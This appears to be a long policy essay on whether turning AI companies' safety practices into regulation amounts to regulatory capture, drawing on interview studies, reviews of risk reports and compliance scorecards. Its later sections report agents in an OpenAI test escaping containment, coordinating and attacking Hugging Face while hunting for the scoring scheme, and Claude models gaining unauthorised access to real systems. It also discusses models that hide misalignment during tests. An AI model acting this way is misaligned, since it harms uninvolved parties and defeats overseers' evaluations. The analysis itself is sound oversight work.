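The best-known study of the question in AI is by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with policy experts from government, universities and think tanks. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve, what companies wanted from it, and which channels of influence mattered most. The researchers then counted the interviews in which each channel came up:

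| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies propose default standards and steer discussion toward some risks and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise flattering examples |
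| Status | 7 | Officials defer to well-known executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content and host events with news outlets |

Agenda-setting is the most directly relevant to codification. The experts' examples included Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the 2023 White House commitments, which one think-tank executive said "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer described a subtler version, in which companies prefer to argue over technical details. The staffer compared challenging them on these details to disputing a strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

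Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think US policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. They add that industry participation is inevitable and often useful, and that they did not choose their interviewees at random.

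The interviews are decent evidence of industry action under Carpenter and Moss's test, but they provide little evidence about whether policy has shifted. They also predate the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call, so they cannot show that companies steered any of those texts.

Wei and colleagues mostly propose ways to make governments less dependent on companies. They want more technical staff in government and civil society, independent funding for researchers and auditors, stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry jobs, and disclosure of lobbying. They also want groups outside the industry to take part before a law is drafted, because its first framing tends to stick. But most of their interviewees thought transparency rules would not be enough by themselves, and many saw no practical cure for officials' admiration of the companies.

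### A regulator that learns from the firm

OpenAI's blueprint for a US federal law is a good test of the critics' claims because a company wrote it and it proposes much more than freedom from regulation. OpenAI wrote that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules. It proposed mandatory pre-release testing of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, along with annual independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In her review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan set aside OpenAI's motives and asked what each provision would need to work.

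Khan's analysis shows how a regulator can come to depend on the firm it regulates. CAISI would have to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it has no accepted way to do so for some dangers, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the measurements together with frontier developers and rely on figures that the developers share. If the developers overlook a danger, or would rather not measure it, the regulator's method will probably miss it too, and later inspectors using that method would find nothing wrong. Although CAISI would formally be the author, Khan concludes that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime".

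The public reports have a similar weakness. Under the blueprint, a company would write its own safety framework, report on how it had followed that framework, and decide what to redact to protect security or trade secrets. It would hire and pay an auditor to check its compliance, including whether it had kept to its framework. Nobody would be responsible for checking whether the framework was good enough or the redactions were fair. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which would fix part of this with little extra work.

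Defenders reply that writing standards takes expertise, and Khan agrees that some industry input is unavoidable because much of that expertise is inside the labs. A regulator that refused the companies' data would not be more independent in any useful way, because it would know less about the models.

There is also some evidence that companies do not dominate the formal flow of information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil-society organisations and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control of the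 information.

That result weakens the idea that companies overwhelm officials with their own studies. It is weaker evidence against the dependence Khan describes, which comes from unpublished test results, joint development of methods and access to models. A company that supplies the only measurements of its own system can influence officials without citing many papers.

### Costs that fall harder on rivals

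Suppose a law requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, an outside audit and a team to handle incident reports. A company that already does all this pays almost nothing extra. A smaller rival has to set it all up, and much of the cost is the same whether a firm has ten million customers or ten thousand. Some rivals stay out of the market, so the incumbent gains even though the law binds it too. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law because this forces "competitors . . . to be operating at that level".

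Useful rules can also favor large firms over small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies handle the cost of proving that medicines are safe and effective far better than small innovators do. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to close or sell.

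OpenAI promised in the blueprint to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups and to target only the most capable systems. Khan replies that OpenAI provides no way to keep this promise. The audits and tests would burden startups as they try to enter the frontier tier, and how much depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for the tests. OpenAI specified neither. OpenAI also asked for legal certainty that companies may share safety information, which Khan reads as a request for protection from antitrust law. Sharing news of attacks has good precedents, but rivals who exchange evaluation methods and lessons from releases could also use the channel to coordinate when they release models. Khan also worries that if federal agencies may buy only models that have passed a recognised evaluation, they may end up choosing from a short list of incumbents.

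Defenders have a good answer to this objection. The staffer described a selfish motive, but the result is the minimum standard that defenders want. If a test for biological weapons risk is worth running, the public gains when a rival has to run it, whatever the first company hoped to achieve. A high threshold would also exempt almost everyone who cannot already afford a very expensive training run. The objection still applies to firms close to the threshold and to requirements that cost money without reducing risk, but critics need to name those requirements. The government could also weaken the objection by paying for the evaluations itself.

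### Existing practice as the measure of the reasonable

Critics of codification mainly argue that company practices gradually come to limit what standards require. A company adopts a practice that suits it, and a government that needs a text quickly lists the practice as an example. The next drafters treat the list as the range of available options. Anyone who asks for more then has to prove that it is feasible, though nobody has to prove that the listed practices are sufficient.

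*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models once they are in use, argues that industry self-regulation can advance only the measures that participating vendors have already turned into products. A voluntary commitment therefore formalises existing measures and creates no new ones, producing "a floor that binds only the signatories". Some stricter measures cannot arise this way. For example, technical methods for proving which model ran on which hardware need a trusted outsider to check the proof, and an industry regulating itself does not supply one.

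Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, has been open about using existing texts in this way. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Lehane wants California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar AI safety laws first. Congress would then recognise the resulting de facto standard as the national one instead of drafting one from scratch. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" in the blueprint.

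Khan's reading shows how much OpenAI's definition of safety determines what its plan covers. OpenAI defined safety as protection from catastrophe, which leaves out privacy, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. She finds this defensible because catastrophic harm is the worst kind, but also convenient because the omitted harms drive most AI regulation and impose the steadiest costs on a company selling products. Under the plan, CAISI would test models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the safeguard would weaken as the agency got busier. Khan adds that presenting a fully drafted plan as urgent encourages Congress to adopt it whole.

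Defenders reply that a company's self-interest does not show that the rules it proposes are bad. Elected legislatures passed the state laws that OpenAI wants to copy, and a whistleblower provision protects employees equally well whoever suggested it. OpenAI also did not control the range of options legislators could consider. Anthropic's June proposal, published eight days later, differed sharply from OpenAI's and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

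The override of state laws deserves the most suspicion. OpenAI wanted Congress to displace state rules on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was in place. Khan points out that many of the federal methods do not exist and will take years to build. If Congress overrides the states first, it will remove working law before a replacement exists, and structural changes of this kind are the hardest to undo. That would be a strong candidate for corrosive capture. Until Congress does it, though, policy has not shifted, and the blueprint is ordinary, public lobbying.

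### The unpublished US framework

The White House's secret plan for voluntary model testing, which Londoño questioned, gave critics an example of rules that the largest companies could read and the public could not. An executive order in June 2026 had directed officials to create a plan under which the government could examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An official said in early August that the plan was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On 4 August the White House presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the text.

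Most of what outsiders learned about the framework came from people who had been briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, and that one person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the tests used to decide may be classified. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open-weight models are exempt.

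Smaller and open-source developers had mostly not taken part in the discussions. Nolan found some of them worried about the exemption, even though it seemed to help them by leaving them with fewer obstacles than the leaders. Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and feared that customers would drift toward closed models that looked "government-approved". This differs from the usual complaint about compliance costs, because the large firms would bear the burden of review. Their advantage would come from the official stamp and from knowing the criteria beforehand.

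More than 25 organisations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to release the text, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing the rules, though they accepted that security might justify withholding some parts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups that led the letter, had objected in August: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Gao reports that five Democratic senators also asked for the criteria.

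The argument for secrecy is that publishing a threshold for hacking ability could help developers tune a model to fall just under it, or help attackers learn what the government can detect. That may justify hiding the test questions, but it's a poor reason to hide who is covered, what the review involves and who runs it.

It is harder to say whether this was capture. The administration chose not to publish, and unless the companies pressed for that, the episode does not meet the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that concerns intent and action. The companies were also under pressure from the government. Gao reports that in June the government used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and an analyst at Georgetown University doubted that a company could refuse a "voluntary" review once the White House saw a security risk. Private pressure from a government can produce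 rules as opaque as those that result from company lobbying.

The episode also shows a gap in the Paris Call, whose signatories promise to comply with national safety standards but not to ensure that others can read them.

### Public authors, company witnesses

Critics propose that public bodies write the rules and companies give evidence. A company would hand over test results, give evaluators access to its models, answer questions and criticise drafts in the open, as drug makers and airlines do. Khan's conditions for CAISI are that it publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep final authorship. When a public body changes binding rules, she wants it to consult openly and give reasons. Public consultation lets rivals and academics examine company arguments and point out what is missing.

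Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to certify a new industry of private auditors. Governments use private assessors when there are too many cases to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner, and would not be paid by the firms they assess. Many critics would also give these staff the power to stop a release.

A competent regulator would be hard to staff. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks more of that money would go to secure facilities for classified work and to experts who can earn far more in industry than to computing. The people who know how to test frontier models have mostly worked at frontier labs, so a competent regulator will hire from the companies it supervises. Khan recommends cooling-off periods and rules that keep officials away from decisions about former employers.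 These measures help, but they do not remove the shared habits of thought that Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture.

Defenders can also point out that governments are slow to write rules. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. AI models change several times in four years. Critics can answer that the delay came from the difficulty of defining an incident, and that a company would find it just as hard. That is fair, but a company can adopt an imperfect definition next week and revise it the week after, and a regulator usually cannot.

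### Requirements that came before the science

Critics dispute the knowledge argument's implication that rules have to wait for practice. They reply that regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors set requirements while the safety science was still immature, which pushed companies to produce the science needed to meet them. This works because the burden of proof is on the company. A regulator who doesn't know how to show that a product is safe can still refuse approval until the company shows that it is.

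Drug regulation best supports the argument. In 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 it also required proof that the drug worked, from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Many drugs then on the market had never been through such a study, and the Food and Drug Administration did not specify in detail what one had to include until 1970. Companies learned to run controlled trials largely because they could not sell drugs without them.

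The US government required licences for private nuclear reactors from 1954, before any commercial plant had an operating record. It made up for this lack of experience with wide safety margins and heavy containment buildings. An AI regulator could similarly demand strict security and limited release for any model whose abilities testers could not measure well.

Critics also cite aviation, though it supports their case less well. The United States began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots under a 1926 law that leaders of the young industry had lobbied for because they thought passengers would not trust flying otherwise. Wildeford uses aviation to show that voluntary practice can grow into law. But certification gave false assurance where the science was missing. British authorities certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because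 nobody had properly understood how repeated pressurisation weakens a metal cabin.

Defenders can draw a general objection from the Comet. If a regulator demands proof of safety before anyone knows what would count as proof, it must either approve nothing or give official approval on weak evidence. Critics who think the next generation of models could cause a catastrophe would accept the first outcome, and some would welcome it. Defenders tend to expect the second, since no government has been eager to halt its own leading companies.

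Academic doctors and statisticians, not drug companies, developed the controlled trial. The British Medical Research Council published a trial of a tuberculosis treatment in 1948, fourteen years before Congress demanded evidence of that kind from drug companies. Congress could require trials that the industry seldom ran because people outside the industry had shown how to run them.

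## Who had working evaluation and security practice

The knowledge argument depends on frontier developers having been the only ones with working safety practice when governments began writing AI safety texts in 2023. This combines two factual claims, that nobody else had such practice and that the developers' practice worked. The claims need different evidence, because a company could be the only one with a particular test even if the test was poor.

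### Where the methods came from

ARC Evals, an outside non-profit team that later became METR, ran the best-known early test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, and Anthropic did the same with Claude. The testers examined whether a model could copy itself to new computers and obtain the money and computing power to keep running. They connected it to software that let it run commands and plan over many steps, then set it parts of the job, such as installing a language model on a new server. The GPT-4 versions they tested were not capable of the job. According to OpenAI's documentation, the result was limited because ARC Evals could not train the model further for the task and did not test the version released to the public.

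ARC Evals therefore supplied the tasks and the judgement, while OpenAI controlled which model the testers saw and what they could do to it. Biological testing was divided similarly. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with outside biosecurity specialists, who questioned its models and judged the answers. RAND, a US research institute, ran one of several assessments that METR cites in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. RAND's researchers asked small teams to plan a biological attack, gave them all internet access and some a language model as well, and had experts score the plans. They found no statistically significant difference between the scores of teams with and without the model.

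The design comes from controlled trials in medicine, not from AI companies. But a company can run the trial on a version of its model without trained refusals, which shows what a skilled jailbreaker or someone who stole the model could get from it. In 2023, outsiders could do this with a frontier model only if its developer let them.

Capability thresholds were newer than the tests. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, and a week later ARC Evals published a post urging every developer to adopt one. Anthropic had thanked ARC Evals for its help, so the two seem to share the credit. As Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Anthropic modelled the policy's "AI Safety Levels" loosely on US biosafety levels, which since the 1980s have matched a laboratory's precautions to the danger of its microbes.

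When governments adopted thresholds, they were copying a company's written plan that had almost no track record. The White House commitments of July 2023 came before any company had published a framework. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, the British government included scaling policies in a catalogue of nine safety practices. At the time of the Seoul commitments, the oldest policy was eight months old, and no company had yet needed to apply the stronger safeguards that a serious threshold requires. Anthropic first did so in May 2025, as a precaution, for Claude Opus 4.

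Governments started with money and very few people. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported that the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived that June. The Taskforce hired quickly, contracted with ARC Evals and other specialist groups, and in November became the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). In 2024 the Institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. The claim that no government could test a frontier model by itself was therefore fair in the summer of 2023 but doubtful a year later.

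AI companies lacked the knowledge to write good tests for nuclear weapons risks, because the information that separates a dangerous answer from a harmless one is secret. Anthropic had to rely on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which began testing the company's models in 2024.

Of these practices, weight security owes the least to AI companies. Requiring two people to approve access and logging every copy are ordinary information security, and ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing it, dates from 2005. Anthropic's July 2023 advice on protecting frontier models recommended two-person control and existing standards for secure software development. RAND's study of weight theft, published in full in 2024, listed 38 ways for an attacker to get at the weights and described five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. The new difficulty was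 that a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars is a set of files small enough to copy, and the company has to load them onto many machines to serve its customers. Developers knew their own machines best, but specialists in banks, cloud companies and intelligence agencies knew at least as much about thieves.

In 2023 only the firms had unreleased models, computing power and usage records, all of which a company can hand over or share. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that the depth of access let it state the risk more firmly than in its earlier projects. METR brought its own methods, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which asked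 agents to hack METR's infrastructure. A government with legal power to demand access could have made the same arrangement sooner, although in 2023 it would have had to hire or contract nearly all the testers.

### What the frameworks and the older standards each contain

Governments did not have to choose between company practice and a blank page, because international standards for managing risk already existed. ISO 31000 is the general one, and ISO/IEC 23894, which came out in early 2023, applies it to AI. Medical device makers have their own, ISO 14971. Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers from Oxford, think tanks and standards organisations, compared these with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, which they chose as the most established. The main differences are these:

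| Step | Company frameworks | Older standards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Capability thresholds for named dangers, mostly in words | Limits in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, with reasons |
| Finding risks | A list fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking | A procedure for finding risks, including gaps in what the organisation knows |
| Measuring | Model evaluations, with early signs that trigger deeper testing | Several techniques together, ending in an estimate of the risk |
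| Reducing | Misuse filters, staged release, layers of defence | A reasoned plan, a check that it works, and a judgement on the risk that remains |
| Involving outsiders | Third-party stress tests, in some frameworks | Consultation, but rarely outside testing |
| Reporting incidents | Channels for serious incidents, in some frameworks | Little or nothing explicit in the general standards |

Companies had most of the practice specific to frontier AI. Under ISO 31000, an organisation starts by defining the purpose and setting of what it is assessing, which is hard to do for a model with no single purpose. Under some company frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's, testers give the model extra software and tools so that the results reflect what users will be able to build with it. Ziosi and colleagues found nothing like this in the AI standards, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.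 In 2023, a regulator with only the standards would have known how to organise a risk department but not which tests to run.

The standards are much better at connecting a test result to a risk. Aviation authorities accept fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. An engineer can estimate how often each part fails, combine the estimates and compare the total with the limit. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology has no such limit, and it does not specify how many novices would try to make a weapon, how many would succeed or how many people would die. It is also unclear whether a company's thresholds for biological weapons and automated research correspond to the same level of risk.

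A developer can reasonably answer that, without a record of AI catastrophes, any rate it gave would be invented. But most of what Ziosi and colleagues recommend needs no such record. They want companies to define risk and the baseline they measure it against, give reasons for each threshold, explain how they combine the results of several tests, and record how they handle weak evidence. ISO 14971 has another rule that would transfer easily. A device maker may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences between the two devices could cause harm. Anthropic and Meta also compare new models with earlier ones to decide how much testing the new ones need, but their frameworks do not make clear whether anyone examines the differences this way.

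The comparison covers published documents, and companies may do more internally. But the published text matters most when turning practice into standards, because other drafters copy it. They would have copied good tests along with thin reasoning about what the tests were for. Medical device makers and other industries already used standards that contained the missing reasoning.

### What outside reviewers found

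A test for danger works only if a dangerous model would get a different result from a safe one. The evidence on whether company practice meets this standard is mixed, and most of it concerns Anthropic, which has published long risk reports and let METR review them. Rivals that publish less have drawn less criticism, but that isn't evidence that their tests are better.

Some of the tests have changed what a company did. Amodei wrote, in an exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that uplift trials had produced concerning results, that Anthropic had put strong biological safeguards on its models because of them, and that it had seen and blocked potential attempts at misuse. This is the company's own account, but a trial that leads a firm to restrict its product to its own disadvantage can at least produce unwelcome results. The safeguards were less reliable than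 the trials. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous requests.

Anthropic's argument about automated research was weaker still. In February 2026 it judged the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development to be very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had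 appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports of such automation.

The hardest thing to test is misalignment, because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detects a test. METR (2026) had made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists the problem among its own limitations. Its case there runs roughly as follows:

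1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely, judging by earlier models, by experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and by its alignment tests.
4. If some misalignment remains, monitoring and other controls will probably prevent a catastrophe.

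Three METR researchers examined this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. That fits an earlier exercise, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

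Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, though it cut nothing. Giving its argument to critics and letting them publish an unfavorable assessment was good practice. But that openness doesn't make the alignment tests any better, and governments copy the tests when they write evaluation into a code.

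Even tests of ability, which are the more dependable kind, stop being informative as models improve. By August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, because models scored so near the top that the results could no longer show how much stronger a new one was. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much fuller access for that work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. That reason may be sincere, and it is a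 sensible safety concern in a race, but the redactions prevent other evaluators from checking METR's judgement.

### When the test itself escaped

Testing a model's hacking ability is itself hazardous. To learn the worst the model could do, testers commonly run it without the safeguards that block hacking requests in the released product. The main protection left is containment, meaning barriers that keep the model inside a simulated network and off the real internet.

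In July 2026, containment failed during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. The agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and over several days many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on site at OpenAI for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

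The failure harmed Hugging Face and also made the evaluation's scores less valid. When agents pool their work, their score no longer measures what one agent can do alone, and a score from agents that search for the marking scheme partly reflects their skill at finding it. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the incident surprised OpenAI's officials. In August the company announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

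Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

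Anthropic's account of the causes changed over the summer. In a letter to Congress, which drew a criticism that Mowshowitz reprinted, the company said the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that view in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

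These events give little support to critics who would rather have public bodies do the testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's own tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was a different kind of failure, but it still surprised a government evaluator with several years' experience. In 2026, nobody inside or outside the companies could claim a dependable record of containing the strongest models during tests. The company did hold the 481 million transcripts and the computing power to search them, an advantage that an outsider could not have matched without its cooperation.

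A government that copied the developers' practice therefore copied methods that varied widely in quality. Tests of whether a model can help a novice with a pathogen, or finish a research task, give results that people can check, and a poor score on a careful test is decent evidence that the model is not yet dangerous in that way. METR's agreement that the risk was low depended largely on such evidence. As models improve, they will stop scoring poorly on these tests, and the argument for safety will have to rest on alignment tests and monitoring, which METR trusted least.

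## Whether written commitments hold companies to a minimum

A minimum standard doesn't have to require anything new of the companies whose practice it describes. When Anthropic signs a promise to publish a safety framework that it has already published, critics take this as a sign that the text is empty. But to be useful, the standard only has to improve the practice of the companies that would otherwise do least, and stop every company, including the leaders, from dropping below the written level once that level becomes expensive.

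Researchers can use public documents to partly check whether written commitments hold companies to a minimum. They can count the companies that published frameworks, compare successive versions, and look for evidence that a company did what it promised. They can seldom see inside a company, so they know much more about what companies wrote than about what they did.

### The Seoul deadline

At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three frameworks existed when they signed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR's first comparison that August covered only three. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve, all from companies that had signed at Seoul or joined later. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon each published in about the last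 week before the deadline. That timing is hard to explain unless the promise caused at least some of it, and it is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment can get companies that had done less to act.

The number of published frameworks then stopped growing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight signatories that had not published a full framework. Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM had summarised its existing governance practices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published nothing comparable. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, never signed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve frameworks in early 2026, a year after the deadline.

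The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit that campaigns on AI companies' promises, graded the sixteen original signatories when the deadline passed. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta, which had just published a framework. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The grades are a campaigning group's judgement, but its main complaint, that the risk thresholds were vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft, fits what less partisan reviewers have found.

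The later frameworks are also less complete. All three original frameworks contain all nine elements on METR's list, but only three of the nine later ones do, and Cohere's contains only four elements. xAI's first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and its fuller version came out six months late.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. This gives some support to the case for building standards on developers' practice, because a standard that combined the best of each framework would ask a great deal of the typical company. But that standard would still earn only about half the marks, and the Seoul commitments did not set one, since they left each company to write its own framework.

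Legal deadlines seem to have had more effect on what the frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Meta and xAI had been among the late companies. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

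### Scoring the White House promises

A company can publish a framework and ignore it. The most careful study of whether companies kept their promises concerns an earlier text, the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed conference paper from 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024.

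The eight commitments are loosely worded, so Wang and colleagues first broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on weight security, for instance, was split into cybersecurity practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

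| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 41% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that the leading developers founded in July 2023, took the top six places.

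Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no image or sound models. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still the highest for any commitment. Weight security scored lowest, at 17%, with eleven companies at zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, which cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Bounties for outsiders who report flaws scored second lowest, at 34%.

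A company can score low without having broken its promises. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a firm has good reason to keep its weight security private. A zero may mean that the company did the work but did not describe it. Wang and colleagues respond that for each weight-security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Some companies also signed promises that hardly applied to them, since a firm like Salesforce or Palantir mostly builds on other companies' models.

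High scores are weak evidence too. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Every company earned a point for joining a US government consortium, whether or not it shared anything there. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which they would have advertised anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government non-public information.

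The gap between the groups is the most useful result for the argument about minimum standards. The later signatories had more than fifteen months to catch up and did not get close. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores mostly show who was careful before signing. Comparing the companies with their own practices before 2023 would settle how much the commitments changed what they did. The researchers asked governments to make that comparison possible, and proposed that companies report, six months after any new commitment, on what they had done because of it.

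### Promises that met a product launch

A written minimum matters most when meeting it would delay a release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the Midas Project's record of such cases, three of which involve launches within a few months of each other.

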